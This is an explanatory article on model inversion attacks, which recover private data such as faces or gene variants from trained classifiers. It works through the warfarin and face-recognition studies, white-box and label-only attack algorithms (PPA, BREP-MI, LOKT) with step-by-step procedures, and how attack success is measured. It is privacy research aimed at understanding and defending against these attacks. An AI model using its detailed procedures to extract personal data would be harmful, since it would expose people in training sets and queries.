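# Model inversion attacks and the defence of masking how a model's output depends on fine details of its input

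## What is a model inversion attack?

A model inversion attack is an attempt to recover private data from a trained machine-learning model. The attacker may use the model's answers to queries or, if available, the numbers inside the model. The attack may reveal a hidden fact about one person, such as a gene variant, or produce a recognisable picture of someone whose photographs were in the training data. The risk matters because organisations often share models much more freely than data. Medical researchers, for example, may keep patient records private but publish the dosing formula they fitted to them.

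### A face classifier and its answers

Suppose a company trains a model to recognise its 200 employees. A camera at the door sends the model a photograph, and the model returns a name and a probability, such as "Alice Moreau, 0.93". This model is a classifier, which means it assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, called classes. Here the classes are the 200 names. The model under attack is called the target model.

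That single probability comes from a longer list. *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) describes a classifier as two functions in sequence. The first, f̃, takes the input x and computes a score for each class. In the paper's face experiments, x was a list of roughly 10,300 pixel values between 0 and 1. The list of scores is called the confidence vector. The second function, t, picks the class with the highest score, so the final answer is f(x) = t(f̃(x)). Many commercial services return both the class and the scores. A service that returns only the class gives a hard label.

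Confidence scores reveal more about the input than hard labels do, because they respond to small changes in nearly any input. If Alice turns her head slightly, her probability may drop from 0.93 to 0.91, and anyone who reads the confidence vector can see it. The hard label stays the same unless the picture crosses a decision boundary, the surface in the space of all possible inputs where one class overtakes another as the highest-scoring.

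### What the attacker can see

With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and can calculate exactly how each pixel affects each score. With black-box access, the attacker can only send queries and read the answers, which are typically confidence vectors. Label-only access is the narrowest form of black-box access, where every answer is a hard label. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) count label-only recovery among the feasible attacks in their survey *Model Inversion Attacks*, although in 2015 Fredrikson and colleagues thought that recovering a face from class labels alone "would seem impossible".

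Researchers use "white-box" and "black-box" in different ways. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reserve "white-box" for an attacker who knows everything about the system, including its training data, and call attackers with partial knowledge "grey-box". Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a review of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions, object that "black-box" now covers anything from a service that returns only a label to one that returns the full gradient, a list of how strongly each input value affects the output. They cite an experiment by Milli and colleagues in which copying a digit-recognition network to 95% accuracy took 1,000 label queries but only ten gradient queries. A claim that a defence stops black-box attackers therefore means little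 unless one knows what information the attackers received from each query.

### Three attacks under one name

Researchers use "inversion" for three different aims, and each of them puts different people at risk.

One kind is attribute inference, which means working out a hidden attribute of the person a query is about. In *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice* (2019), the attacker knows every value in a person's record except one, knows how common each possible value of the missing attribute is, and sees the model's output for the full record. The attacker then tries to infer the missing value. This threatens the privacy of the queried person, who need not have been in the training set. Some definitions are narrower. In *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* (2022), the adversary looks for sensitive attributes in the model's training data. People in the training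 data can be more exposed than others. When Fredrikson and colleagues attacked decision trees built on lifestyle surveys, using the counts of training records that the trees stored, they inferred sensitive answers with no false positives for people in the training data and did much worse for everyone else.

An attribute inference attack shows that a model leaks information only to the extent that it outperforms guesses made without the model. Anyone who knows a person's age, job and income can already guess a good deal more about them. *Class Attribute Inference Attacks* (2023) reports that Jayaraman and Evans tested earlier black-box attacks against this baseline and found that they revealed no more than a comparable attacker could infer without access to the model.

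The second aim is to recover the queried input. Someone else submits a photograph or a medical record, and the attacker obtains the output and tries to reconstruct the input from it. Zhou and colleagues list a 2019 method for images in which the attacker sends generic public pictures to the target model, collects the prediction vectors, and trains a second network, called an inverse model, to turn such vectors back into pictures. The person at risk is whoever appears in the submitted input, who may have no connection with the training data. For this reason, Oksuz and colleagues recommend distinguishing the caller who sends the query, the data subject whom the record describes, and the adversary. If a hospital queries a diagnostic model about a patient and a third party intercepts the reply, these roles belong to three different parties, and limiting the third party's queries would not protect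 the patient.

In the third case the attacker starts with only a class, say the name Alice Moreau, and searches for an image that the target model scores highly under that name. The result is called a class representative, a reconstructed input that shows what the class looks like. This attack threatens people in the training set, though how badly depends on what a class is. Reconstructing the class "cat" gives a generic cat and harms nobody, but if each class is one person, the attacker obtains a face. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (2022) also uses the example of facial recognition, and notes that although the attack reconstructs no individual training record, aggregate information can still be sensitive when the label is an identity.

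A class representative is not a copy of a training record. The company may have trained on twenty photographs of Alice, and the reconstruction may resemble her while matching none of the twenty in pose, lighting or background. Vassilev and colleagues write that inversion generates images semantically similar to those in the training set but "cannot directly reconstruct the training data". Zhou and colleagues use a slightly broader definition, in which the attacker minimises the distance between the recovered data and the real training data. They add that attacks usually recover representative examples, attributes or a subset of the records rather than the whole set. Some methods do recover closer copies, but the NIST taxonomy describes them separately, under data reconstruction. One recovers training samples from the weights of certain small networks, and another recovers a single record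 for an attacker who already knows all the others.

The distinction may not reassure Alice much, since a recognisable face is enough to identify her. But it matters a great deal for measurement, because an attack on her class succeeds when the picture looks like her, whether or not it matches any photograph of her.

### Membership inference and model extraction

Membership inference is one of two other attacks often discussed alongside model inversion. The attacker already holds a record and tries to determine whether it was in the model's training dataset, as described in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016). Confirming that it was can do harm even if the attacker reconstructs nothing, for instance when the training set is a study of patients with a rare disease.

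Model extraction copies the model instead of the data, usually by training a substitute on the target model's answers until the two agree. Wang and Luan (2026) point out in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* that extraction can still be a step towards inversion, since an attacker with a good copy can study its weights.

### Origin in drug dosing and face recognition

The term comes from a study of warfarin, a blood thinner that is hard to dose because the right amount can differ tenfold between patients, and too little risks a stroke while too much risks uncontrolled bleeding. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) took a linear model that predicts a patient's dose from age, height, weight, medical history and two genes, and used it to infer patients' genes from their doses. Their attacker knew a patient's stable dose and some background facts, tried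 each possible gene variant, and kept the one that best explained the dose. With 2,644 patients in the training cohort and 853 held back for testing, the attack identified a genetic marker with up to 58% accuracy, against 36% for guessing from how common each variant is. A model trained specifically to predict the marker did only about 5% better. The attack was about 4% more accurate for patients in the training cohort than for others, so most of what it revealed applied to any warfarin patient, not just to those who had contributed data.

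That method tries every candidate value, which is feasible for a gene with three variants but not for a photograph with thousands of pixels. The 2015 paper instead used the confidence scores to guide a search for an image that raised the score for a given name. With a name and access to a face recognition model, Fredrikson and colleagues produced blurry but recognisable portraits. For the simplest of three models, crowd workers who saw a portrait picked the right person out of a line-up more than 80% of the time on average. Within a year, use of the word had therefore widened from the first of the three meanings to the third.

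### How official bodies define the threat

Official descriptions also use the term in different ways. The NIST taxonomy credits the Fredrikson work with introducing attacks "that reconstruct class representatives from the training data", which is the third meaning, and lists attribute inference as a separate attack. The description from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, is closer to the first. In its guidance for organisations that use AI, *Information security and integrity*, the attacker already has some personal information about specific people in the training data and infers more about them.

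The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which promotes consistent application of EU data protection law across countries, mentions model inversion without defining it. The Irish regulator had asked whether a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous, in which case the law would not apply to the model itself. The EDPB answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that this depends on the case. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even when nobody designed the model to reveal it. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training data is insignificant, and so is the likelihood that someone could obtain such data through queries, on purpose or by accident. Both assessments must take into account all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

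The EDPB lists model inversion among the attacks a developer might test against, alongside membership inference, attribute inference and others. It cautions that passing a test against known attacks is evidence of resistance to those attacks only.

All three bodies describe inversion as a risk to people in the training data, and none of their accounts covers a patient whose record a hospital submits to a finished model. European law still applies to that patient's data. The EDPB notes that the usual rules govern personal data an operator collects during deployment, even where the model itself is anonymous. But a developer could pass the anonymity test and still run a service whose answers expose the people it is asked about.

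### Why useful answers leak

A personalised model's output has to depend on its input, and an attacker can exploit that dependence. A model that gave every patient the same dose would reveal nothing about anyone's genes, but it would be no use as a personalised model. *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice* explains that attribute inference succeeds because the sensitive attribute and the output are correlated. *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* cites a proof that highly predictive models are also more vulnerable to inversion.

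Protecting genetic privacy can make warfarin treatment less safe. The two genes, together with age and height, account for 54% of the variation in the dose patients need, so a formula that hides the genes doses patients less accurately. Fredrikson and colleagues measured this effect by adding noise under differential privacy, which formally limits how much any one person's record can influence a result. Enough noise stopped the attack, but in simulated clinical trials, models with that much noise exposed patients to a higher risk of stroke, bleeding and death than the usual practice of starting everyone on a fixed dose. The relative risk of death rose as high as 1.26.

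Some applications don't need such fine detail. The door camera only has to output a name. Its users don't need to know that Alice's probability fell by 0.02 when she turned her head, but an attacker may. Defences that add noise to blur such detail rely on this difference. The reasoning applies most directly when the secret is in the query, either as a hidden attribute or as the input itself. It applies less directly to class representatives, because the private information is in the model's weights and the output's dependence on the input only gives the attacker a way to search for it.

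## How does an attacker work back from answers to private data?

Attackers usually work back to private data by running the model forwards on many made-up inputs and keeping the input whose output best fits what they already know. When there are too many possible inputs to try them all, as with photographs, they also need a way to tell how to change an input to improve the fit.

### Inferring a missing attribute

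The warfarin attack of 2014 tests every candidate. Fredrikson and colleagues assumed that the attacker has the dosing formula, its published error statistics, and figures for how common each value of each attribute is. The attacker also knows one patient's stable dose and some other facts about that patient. In the weaker version, these other facts are only age, race, height and weight; in the stronger version, they are everything except the genes. Doctors arrive at the stable dose over weeks of blood tests, and it may differ from the formula's prediction.

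The attack has four steps:

1. List every complete record that fits the known facts, letting each unknown attribute take all its possible values.
2. Run each record through the formula to get a predicted dose.
3. Weight each record by how common its values are, multiplied by how likely the patient's actual dose is given that prediction.
4. Add up the weights of all records that share a gene variant, and pick the variant with the largest total.

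In symbols, the total for a variant t is

score(t) = Σ π(y, f(x)) · p₁(x₁) · p₂(x₂) · … · p_d(x_d)

The sum runs over the candidate records x that contain t. Here y is the patient's actual dose, f(x) is the predicted dose, π(y, f(x)) is the probability that the actual dose is y when the formula predicts f(x), and pᵢ(xᵢ) is the share of people with the value xᵢ for attribute i.

In an example with invented numbers, a patient takes 30 mg a week, and the attacker knows everything except the patient's variant of VKORC1, one of the two genes in the formula. The variants are G/G (36% of people), A/G (34%) and A/A (30%). For this patient, the formula predicts 42 mg with G/G, 33 mg with A/G and 24 mg with A/A. If the formula's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 mg, the three variants get relative weights of 0.117, 0.317 and 0.226, or 18%, 48% and 34% of the total. The attacker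 picks A/G, but will still be wrong about half the time. Without the dose, the best guess would have been G/G, the most common variant.

Fredrikson and colleagues showed that this rule makes the fewest expected errors for an attacker who knows only how common each value is on its own. Such an attacker has to treat the attributes as independent, so the rule can do badly when they are strongly related. It also cannot recover an attribute that the formula barely reflects. For the second gene, CYP2C9, neither the attack nor a model trained specifically to predict the gene was more accurate than always guessing the most common variant, which was right 75% of the time.

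Fredrikson and colleagues also described a model that would reveal almost nothing about an attribute, because it only compares the attribute with a fixed threshold. Many real services return answers of this kind, such as "high risk" or "not high risk". One such answer can rule out much of the attribute's range, though it cannot reveal the exact value.

In *Robust Privacy*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model's answer narrows down a person's private data. They used 100,000 medical insurance records to build and test a classifier that labels people as high-risk or not, from inputs such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results and number of medications. Their attacker has seen the answer "high risk" for one person, perhaps on a shared screen or in a log file. The attacker knows every attribute of that person except age, and can query the same model.

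The attacker submits invented records that differ only in age. Suppose that the answer is "high risk" at 60 and "not high risk" at 0. It must change somewhere in between, and the attacker can find the place by halving the range:

- at 30 the answer is "not high risk", so the change lies between 30 and 60;
- at 45 it is "high risk", so the change lies between 30 and 45;
- at 37.5 it is "high risk" again, which leaves 30 to 37.5;
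- at 33.75 it is "not high risk", which leaves 33.75 to 37.5.

Halving the 60-year range thirteen times narrows it to less than 0.01 years, the precision that Jin and colleagues used. If the answer changes at age 36.5, every age from 36.5 to 60 fits the answer that the attacker saw, and lower ages do not. The ages that fit make up the compatible interval. Here it is 23.5 years long, which is also the median length that Jin and colleagues found for the undefended model.

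The interval ends at 60 by convention. Ages above 60 would also produce "high risk", so a 75-year-old patient's age lies outside the interval. Its length therefore shows how far below 60 the age can fall before the answer changes, not how precisely the attacker knows a patient's age. The task was also unusually clean, since the classifier made no errors on the test records. An attacker could refine the estimate by weighting the ages within the interval by how common they are, as in the warfarin attack.

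### How much of this is just imputation?

Neither example shows how much the model contributed beyond what the attacker could have guessed without it. Statisticians call such guessing imputation, and survey researchers have used it since the 1970s to fill in a missing value with the most probable one given the rest of the record.

*Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) compared attacks that had access to the target model with imputation, in which a neural network trained only on data from the same population filled in the missing values. On census records, always guessing the most common race was right 78% of the time, and imputation was right 82% of the time. An attack that tried each race and kept the one with the highest confidence score for the person's known true class was right only 6% of the time. Multiplying those scores by the probabilities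 from imputation raised the attack's accuracy to 83%, but nearly all of that success came from the population statistics.

This also explains an apparent conflict with *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?*, which reports attacks that clearly outperform guessing without the model. Its baselines were random guessing and always guessing the most common value. Imputation is much harder to beat because it uses everything else in the record. When Jayaraman and Evans rebuilt the paper's confidence-based attack, it too scored 6% on race.

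The objection is weaker when the attacker starts with little data. In another experiment, Jayaraman and Evans had attackers look for Hispanic patients in a large set of Texas hospital records. The table gives the share of each attacker's 100 most confident identifications that were correct.

| Records the attacker already holds | 5,000 | 500 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation, without the model | 62% | 39% | 24% |
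| Attack using the model's answers | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| Attack using the model's weights | 64% | 51% | 50% |

With 5,000 records the model adds almost nothing, but with 50, an attacker who has the weights is right about twice as often as one who has no model. The attack on the weights looks for the neurons whose activity correlates most closely with the sensitive value, and it can find some records that imputation would miss.

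Whether this counts as a privacy breach depends partly on the definition. The attack mostly reveals knowledge about the population, and it exposes people outside the training set about as much as those in it. Some researchers therefore regard it as ordinary science. Jayaraman and Evans agree with Graham Cormode, who argued that a model should count as a privacy risk if it lets someone infer more accurate facts about an individual, whether or not that person's data was used in training. That seems right for a patient whose gene or age someone has inferred. But a defence can only remove what the model adds to the attacker's ability to infer such facts, so any fair test of a defence has to subtract what the attacker could have guessed without the model.

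The warfarin study's baseline ignored what race, height and weight might suggest about a person's genes. So the rise from 36% to 58% shows that the dose and the formula helped, but not how much they would have helped an attacker who was already good at guessing genes from those traits.

### Reconstructing a face with the model's weights

To recover a face, an attacker with the weights turns the search into a minimisation problem. Suppose the target model is the door camera's classifier and the attacker wants to see Alice Moreau. The attacker looks for a list of numbers w that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

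−log P(Alice | G(w)) + λ · penalty(w)

G is an image generator, a neural network that turns w into a picture of a face. The list w is called the latent vector, and the space of all such lists is the latent space. P(Alice | G(w)) is the probability that the target model assigns to Alice's name for that picture. With natural logarithms, the first term is 4.6 when the probability is 0.01 and 0.07 when it is 0.93, so making this term smaller means finding a face that the model classifies as Alice. The penalty grows as the picture becomes less realistic, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

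The attacker begins with a batch of random latent vectors and keeps those whose faces score best. The attacker then uses the model's weights to calculate how a small change to each pixel would alter Alice's probability, and carries the calculation back through the generator to find the effect of a small change to each number in w. The attacker adjusts w slightly in the direction that most increases the probability, generates a new face and repeats. All of this happens on the attacker's private copy of the model, without involving the company.

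The attacker uses a generator because adjusting the pixels directly usually fails on deep networks. Fredrikson and colleagues did adjust pixels directly in 2015, with some smoothing and sharpening, and it worked on their simple models. Zhou and colleagues explain that on deep networks the search ends in adversarial samples, images that score highly for the target class but mean nothing to a person. A deep network responds to faint pixel patterns that people cannot see, and far more meaningless images than real faces will score highly for Alice.

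A generator trained on public photographs rules out most of these images, because nearly everything it produces looks like a face. The generator is usually part of a generative adversarial network (GAN), where it is trained alongside a second network, the discriminator. The discriminator learns to tell generated images from real photographs, and the generator learns to make images that the discriminator classifies as real. The first attack to use a GAN in this way, GMI (2020), also used the discriminator's score to penalise unrealistic images. The public photographs don't have to include Alice. In the standard experiments, none of the people in them appear in the target model's training set.

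*Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) explains this geometrically. Realistic faces occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible images. The direction that raises Alice's score fastest mostly points off this surface, towards meaningless patterns. Calculating the direction through the generator filters out the part that points off the surface and keeps the part that turns one face into another. The paper's attack, AlignMI, strengthens the useful part by averaging the directions calculated for many slightly altered copies of the current image.

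The generator also makes the results harder to interpret, because any output will look like a face whether or not the attack has recovered any information about Alice. Zhou and colleagues list realistic pictures that misrepresent the training data as a recurring failure. Researchers therefore usually count an attack as successful only when a separate model, the evaluator, recognises the person.

The Plug-and-Play Attack (PPA), which Struppek and colleagues published in 2022, is one of two refinements now used as standard tests for defences. It uses a ready-made generator of high-resolution faces, so the attacker can move to a new target model without training another generator. PPA also replaces the −log P term. The slope of that term with respect to the model's raw score for Alice is P − 1, so when P reaches 0.999, the slope is only −0.001 and the search almost stops, even if the face still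 looks little like her. PPA instead uses a loss based on distances in a curved, hyperbolic space, which keeps the slope large enough for the search to continue.

PPA also crops and resizes the generated faces to look more like the photographs in the target model's training set. During the search it randomly alters each face, so that a picture cannot score well only because of one exact arrangement of pixels. Finally, it produces several candidates and selects the best. *From Head to Tail* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts the model evaluations used for one person: 5,000 to choose starting points, 14,000 for the search and 5,000 for the final selection.

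A generator builds its picture in stages, and most attacks change only the latent vector at the start. IF-GMI, which Qiu and colleagues published in 2024, also changes the numbers passed between later stages, within a limit that keeps the result realistic. The search can then reach faces that no single latent vector would produce, which helps when the target looks unlike anyone in the public photographs.

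These attacks are very effective on undefended models. In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) trained a ResNet-152, a common deep image classifier, on photographs from the FaceScrub collection and ran PPA against it. The evaluator identified the right person in 88.2% of cases.

### Searching with hard labels alone

An attacker without the weights cannot calculate which way to change a candidate input. If the service returns confidence vectors, the attacker can still compare candidates by score and improve them by trial and error, but this takes many queries. Li and colleagues say one such attack takes 80,000 queries per person. Their own method, SMILE, needs 3,500 for the first person because it begins with a rough local copy of the model. They note that commercial face recognition services charge $0.001 or more per query,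 so 100,000 queries would cost at least $100. They add that a provider could easily notice so many similar requests.

An attacker who sees only hard labels can't rank candidates. Two faces that the model labels "Alice Moreau" look equally good, although one may have a probability of 0.41 and the other 0.98. Kahla, Chen and colleagues (2022) got round this in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion*. Their attack, BREP-MI, relies on the assumption that the most typical Alice lies deep inside the region that the model assigns to her, far from any decision boundary. The attacker can find out how close a candidate is to the boundary by checking whether nearby faces keep the label.

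The search takes place in the generator's latent space, where each point is a latent vector and stands for one face:

1. Generate random faces until the target model labels one "Alice Moreau", and start from that face's latent vector.
2. Choose 32 random points on a sphere of radius 2 around the current latent vector. Generate a face from each and ask the target model for its label.
3. If some of the faces lose Alice's label, average the directions in which they lie and move the opposite way. If the new point is itself no longer labelled Alice, undo the move and draw fresh probes.
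4. If all 32 keep the label, save the current point, multiply the radius by 1.3 and continue from step 2.
5. Stop after 1,000 rounds without finding a place where the current sphere fits, and return the last point saved.

The estimate of the direction in step 3 is

ĝ = (1/N) Σ Φ(z + R·uₙ)·uₙ

where z is the current latent vector, R the radius, N the number of probes and uₙ the direction of the nth probe. Φ is 0 if that probe keeps Alice's label and −1 if it loses it. The attacker then moves from z to z + αĝ, where α is a third of the radius, up to a maximum of 3.

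In a two-dimensional example, the attacker uses only four probes, to the north, south, east and west, at a radius of 2. The model labels the eastern face "Bob" and the other three "Alice". The three "Alice" probes contribute nothing, and the eastern one contributes a quarter of a unit pointing west. With α at two-thirds, the attacker moves one-sixth of a unit west, away from Bob.

Kahla and colleagues proved that for a linear model, one whose decision boundaries are flat, this estimate approaches the true uphill direction as the radius grows. The boundaries of a deep network curve, so a sphere can become too large for its labels to indicate the best direction well. In their experiments, a larger radius helped at first and then hurt. At the first radius, 2, the evaluator recognised only 23% of the faces, although the target model labelled them all correctly. At radius 7.43 it recognised 72%,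 and at 12.55 it recognised 80% of the targets that reached that radius. The rate fell to 70% at 16.31, which only a fifth of the targets reached. An attacker has no evaluator and no photographs of Alice for comparison, and so cannot tell when to stop increasing the radius.

The probes change the latent vector rather than the pixels directly. Moving 2 units in latent space might alter the shape of a jaw or the direction of the light, which would change thousands of pixels. How much the images from two neighbouring probes differ depends on the generator, so the radius of the sphere is not comparable with a distance between two photographs.

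For a model that recognised 1,000 celebrities, the evaluator accepted 75.67% of the reconstructions for 300 targets. GMI reached 32% with full access to the weights, and a stronger white-box attack reached 82%. But the setting favoured the attacker because the public and private photographs came from the same collection, CelebA. The success rate dropped to 46% when the generator was trained on a different collection.

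Kahla and colleagues report that recovering a representative face takes 10,000 to 16,000 queries. This fits their finding that targets needed an average of about 500 rounds of 32 probes, or about 16,000 queries, to reach radius 9.65. Running the attack until it stops by itself takes considerably more, because the final 1,000 unsuccessful rounds alone use 32,000 queries. The attacker doesn't have to complete those rounds, but can't be sure in advance that they will fail.

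Finding the first face can also be difficult. Li and colleagues generated 20,000 faces from public celebrity photographs and ran them through a model that could recognise 8,631 people. The model matched none of the faces to 65.9% of those people. Doubling the number of faces reduced that share only slightly, because the model assigned most of the extra faces to people who already had many. Someone whose features are rare among the public photographs could therefore be hard to attack with BREP-MI, since the search cannot begin until the model gives a generated face that person's label. Training the generator on more varied photographs helped, but many people still had no match.

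### Copying the model and attacking the copy

Model extraction also works with hard labels. The attacker trains a substitute, or surrogate, and can then use every white-box method on it. *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer* (Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2023) introduced LOKT, the first attack of this kind on hard-label models.

Nguyen and colleagues found that training the surrogate on public photographs labelled by the target model worked poorly. Some people look like very few of the faces in the public photographs, so the surrogate has hardly any training examples for them. The same imbalance makes it hard for BREP-MI to find a starting face.

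LOKT uses a generator to make the missing examples. The generator takes a random vector and a requested name, such as "Alice Moreau", and produces a face. Early in training, the face may look nothing like her, and the target model may label it "Bob". LOKT then trains its own classifier to label that face "Bob", as the target model did. The generator learns from this classifier because the target model's hard labels provide no gradient. As both improve, the target model more often gives the generated face the requested name, and the surrogate gets more examples of the people it was missing.

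After training, the attacker can use that classifier as the surrogate, or generate a large set of labelled faces and train one or more new surrogates on them. The attacker then runs a white-box attack on the surrogate, starting from the part of the generator's latent space that corresponds to Alice.

The white-box attack looks for the face with the highest probability, but the target model never reveals its probabilities. The attack therefore relies on the surrogate's probabilities resembling the target model's, even though the surrogate learned only from labels. Nguyen and colleagues found that faces with a high score on the surrogate usually had a high score on the target model too. Their explanation is that, early in training, a neural network picks up simple patterns that many examples share. Faces with clear signs of Alice's identity therefore soon get high scores on the surrogate, and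 they tend to score highly on the target model as well. Nguyen and colleagues offer this to explain their own results, and other surrogates may behave differently.

LOKT beat BREP-MI by more than 15 percentage points on every benchmark that Nguyen and colleagues tried. BREP-MI has to run a new search for each person, while LOKT uses its queries to build a surrogate model that can be reused to attack everyone the target model recognises. This reuse helps an attacker who targets many people more than one who targets a single person.

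Some other methods derive more detailed information from hard labels. *Label-only Model Inversion Attack* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) uses them to reconstruct confidence scores. The attacker collects photographs from the target class, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and counts how often the model gets the label wrong. If the error rate is μ, the estimated distance to the decision boundary is −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function (unrelated to the Φ in BREP-MI). An error rate of 16% gives a distance of about one σ, and 2.3% gives about two.

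Ye and colleagues converted this distance into a confidence score for the class and divided the remaining probability equally among the others. If the score for one of ten classes is 0.82, each of the other nine gets 0.02. They trained a network to turn these vectors of scores into pictures. But the attacker needs photographs from the target class before starting. In their main example, the attacker already has profile shots of the people and wants to see them from the front, which is a much smaller gain than recovering the face of someone known only by name.

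Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unstoppable Attack*, use no surrogate. They use the target model to label a collection of public photographs, then train a diffusion model, which makes images by gradually removing noise, to produce pictures for each label. Given the label "Alice Moreau", it produces pictures based on the features shared by the people who received that label. The attacker generates several pictures, alters each at random many times, and keeps those that the target model labels consistently.

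*Data-Free Model-Related Attacks* (January 2025) describes the simplest version, in which the attacker sorts AI-generated examples by the target model's labels and picks one at random from each class. Such an example might reveal something sensitive if the class is a rare disease, but it is weak evidence if the class is one person's face, because Kahla and colleagues found that a random face given a person's label almost never represents that person well. Their boundary-repulsion attack, BREP-MI, only starts from such a face. Jin and colleagues still used BREP-MI as a test in their 2026 experiments, where it succeeded on 73% of targets when the model had no defence.

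### The signal each attack needs

The warfarin attack depends on differences between the doses the formula predicts for different gene variants. If the formula's errors were much larger than those differences, an attacker could learn little about the gene from the patient's dose. The search for a patient's age depends on a sharp point at which the answer changes, and BREP-MI similarly depends on detecting which nearby faces lose the target's label. A defence that blurs the answers close to a boundary could interfere with both searches.

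White-box attacks such as PPA and IF-GMI use gradients that the attacker computes from the model's weights. Adding noise to a public service's answers doesn't affect these attacks, because the attacker runs a separate copy of the model on their own computer.

LOKT needs answers from the service, but it can learn from labels for many varied faces, including those far from any boundary. Jin and colleagues argue that inversion attacks rely on fine-grained signals in a model's answers, which is truer of BREP-MI than of LOKT. They also say their defence is not meant to stop an attacker from copying the model's overall behaviour, and LOKT begins by making such a copy.

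## How is attack success measured, and can the figure be trusted?

For reconstructed faces, the usual figure is the attack success rate (ASR), which many papers call attack accuracy. It is the share of reconstructions that a second classifier, the evaluator, assigns to the right person. Researchers train the evaluator on the same private photographs and for the same task as the target model, but usually with a different architecture. If the target model is a ResNet-152, the evaluator may be an Inception-v3. An attack on Alice Moreau succeeds if the evaluator's top answer for the reconstruction is "Alice Moreau".

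The target model can't judge whether the image shows Alice, because the attacker has already adjusted the image until that model identifies it as Alice. Researchers instead use a second network with a different architecture, hoping that it won't share the target model's quirks and will recognise Alice only if the image really shows her. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, trace this procedure to the GMI attack of 2020 and find it in almost all recent studies.

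The evaluator always outputs one of the names it was trained on, with no option for "none of these". FaceScrub, a standard collection of celebrity photographs, covers 530 people, so a random guess would be right about 0.2% of the time.

### Other ways to score a face

Many papers also report top-5 accuracy, which counts an attack as successful if the right name is among the evaluator's five best guesses. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, ran the Plug-and-Play Attack (PPA) on a ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub. With no defence, the top-1 rate was 82.3% and the top-5 rate was 96.1%. With negative label smoothing as a defence, the rates were 10.5% and 27.7%, so 17.2% of attacks failed by the top-1 measure but still had the right name in the top five.

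Distance measures can assess an attack's success without a list of names. FaceNet, a face recognition network, turns each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that pictures of the same person end up close together. The researcher measures how far the reconstruction's embedding is from those of the target's private photographs, and a smaller distance means a closer likeness. In the same experiment, the distance was 0.806 without a defence and 1.217 with negative label smoothing. Some studies use only the nearest private photograph, and others average over several of the nearest.

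The most common realism score, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares the overall statistics of the reconstructed pictures with those of the private ones. As Zhou and colleagues point out, it doesn't measure whether the attack recovered its target. For example, an attack that produced a perfect picture of Bob when aimed at Alice, and of Alice when aimed at Bob, would get an excellent FID.

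None of these measures shows how many of a person's photographs an attack has recovered. Li, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *A Sample-Level Evaluation and Generative Framework for Model Inversion Attacks*, give the example of a private dataset with five pictures. One attack reproduces all five and another reproduces a single picture repeatedly, yet both have perfect accuracy. FID would distinguish the two, but it would also give a worse score to an attack that recovered the same pictures as another plus some duplicates.

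Their alternative matches each reconstruction to the private photograph it most resembles, then gives each photograph a score of 1/(d + c), where d is the distance to its best match and c is a constant that limits the score. A photograph with no match scores 0, and the final figure is the average over all photographs. With c set to 1, the attack that reproduces all five pictures scores 1 and the repetitive one scores 0.2. When Li, Bai and colleagues applied this measure to PPA, many private photographs had no match.

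This matters most where a class is not a person. In a model that diagnoses diseases, the private information is in each patient's scan, so the success rate for classes, whether high or low, would be a poor measure of the risk to patients' privacy.

### Scoring a guessed attribute

An attack that infers a hidden attribute can be scored by accuracy, the share of its answers that are right, but this is misleading when one answer is much more common than the others. *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* uses a survey in which 19.8% of the 15,235 people in the training data said they had watched an X-rated film in the past year. Guessing "no" for everybody is right 80.2% of the time but doesn't identify a single viewer. An earlier attack by Fredrikson and colleagues did almost the same thing against a neural network trained on the survey. It answered "yes" for only six people and was right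 about one of them.

The paper recommends two measures that give such guessing no credit. The G-mean is the square root of the product of two shares, the share of true "yes" cases that the attacker labels "yes" and the share of true "no" cases that the attacker labels "no". The Matthews correlation coefficient runs from −1 (always wrong) through 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (always right).

As an invented example, suppose that 198 people out of 1,000 are viewers, and that an attacker correctly identifies 100 of them but wrongly labels 80 other people as viewers. The attack's accuracy is 82.2%, hardly better than the 80.2% from always guessing "no". Its G-mean is 0.67 and its Matthews coefficient is 0.42, whereas always guessing "no" scores 0 on both. The attack still needs to be compared with imputation, whichever measure is used.

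When the attribute is a number, such as age, researchers can report the length of the compatible interval. At its strongest setting, the defence that Jin and colleagues tested raised the median length from 23.50 years to 29.96. If all ages in the interval were equally likely, the attacker would lose about a third of a bit of information, whereas doubling the interval would remove a full bit. The median also doesn't show how exposed the most vulnerable people are, since one patient's interval could be only two years long even when the median is high.

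### Images that pass without looking like the person

Ho and colleagues suspected that the evaluator accepts many reconstructions that don't resemble the target. To test this, they replaced it with Gemini 2.0, a Google language model that also accepts images. In each query, they gave Gemini one reconstruction and four real photographs of the target, and asked whether they showed the same individual. They told it to allow for ageing, lighting, hairstyles and glasses, and to answer only yes or no. The study covered 27 set-ups combining five attacks, nine target models and three private datasets, one of which was of dog breeds. Four of the set-ups included a defence.

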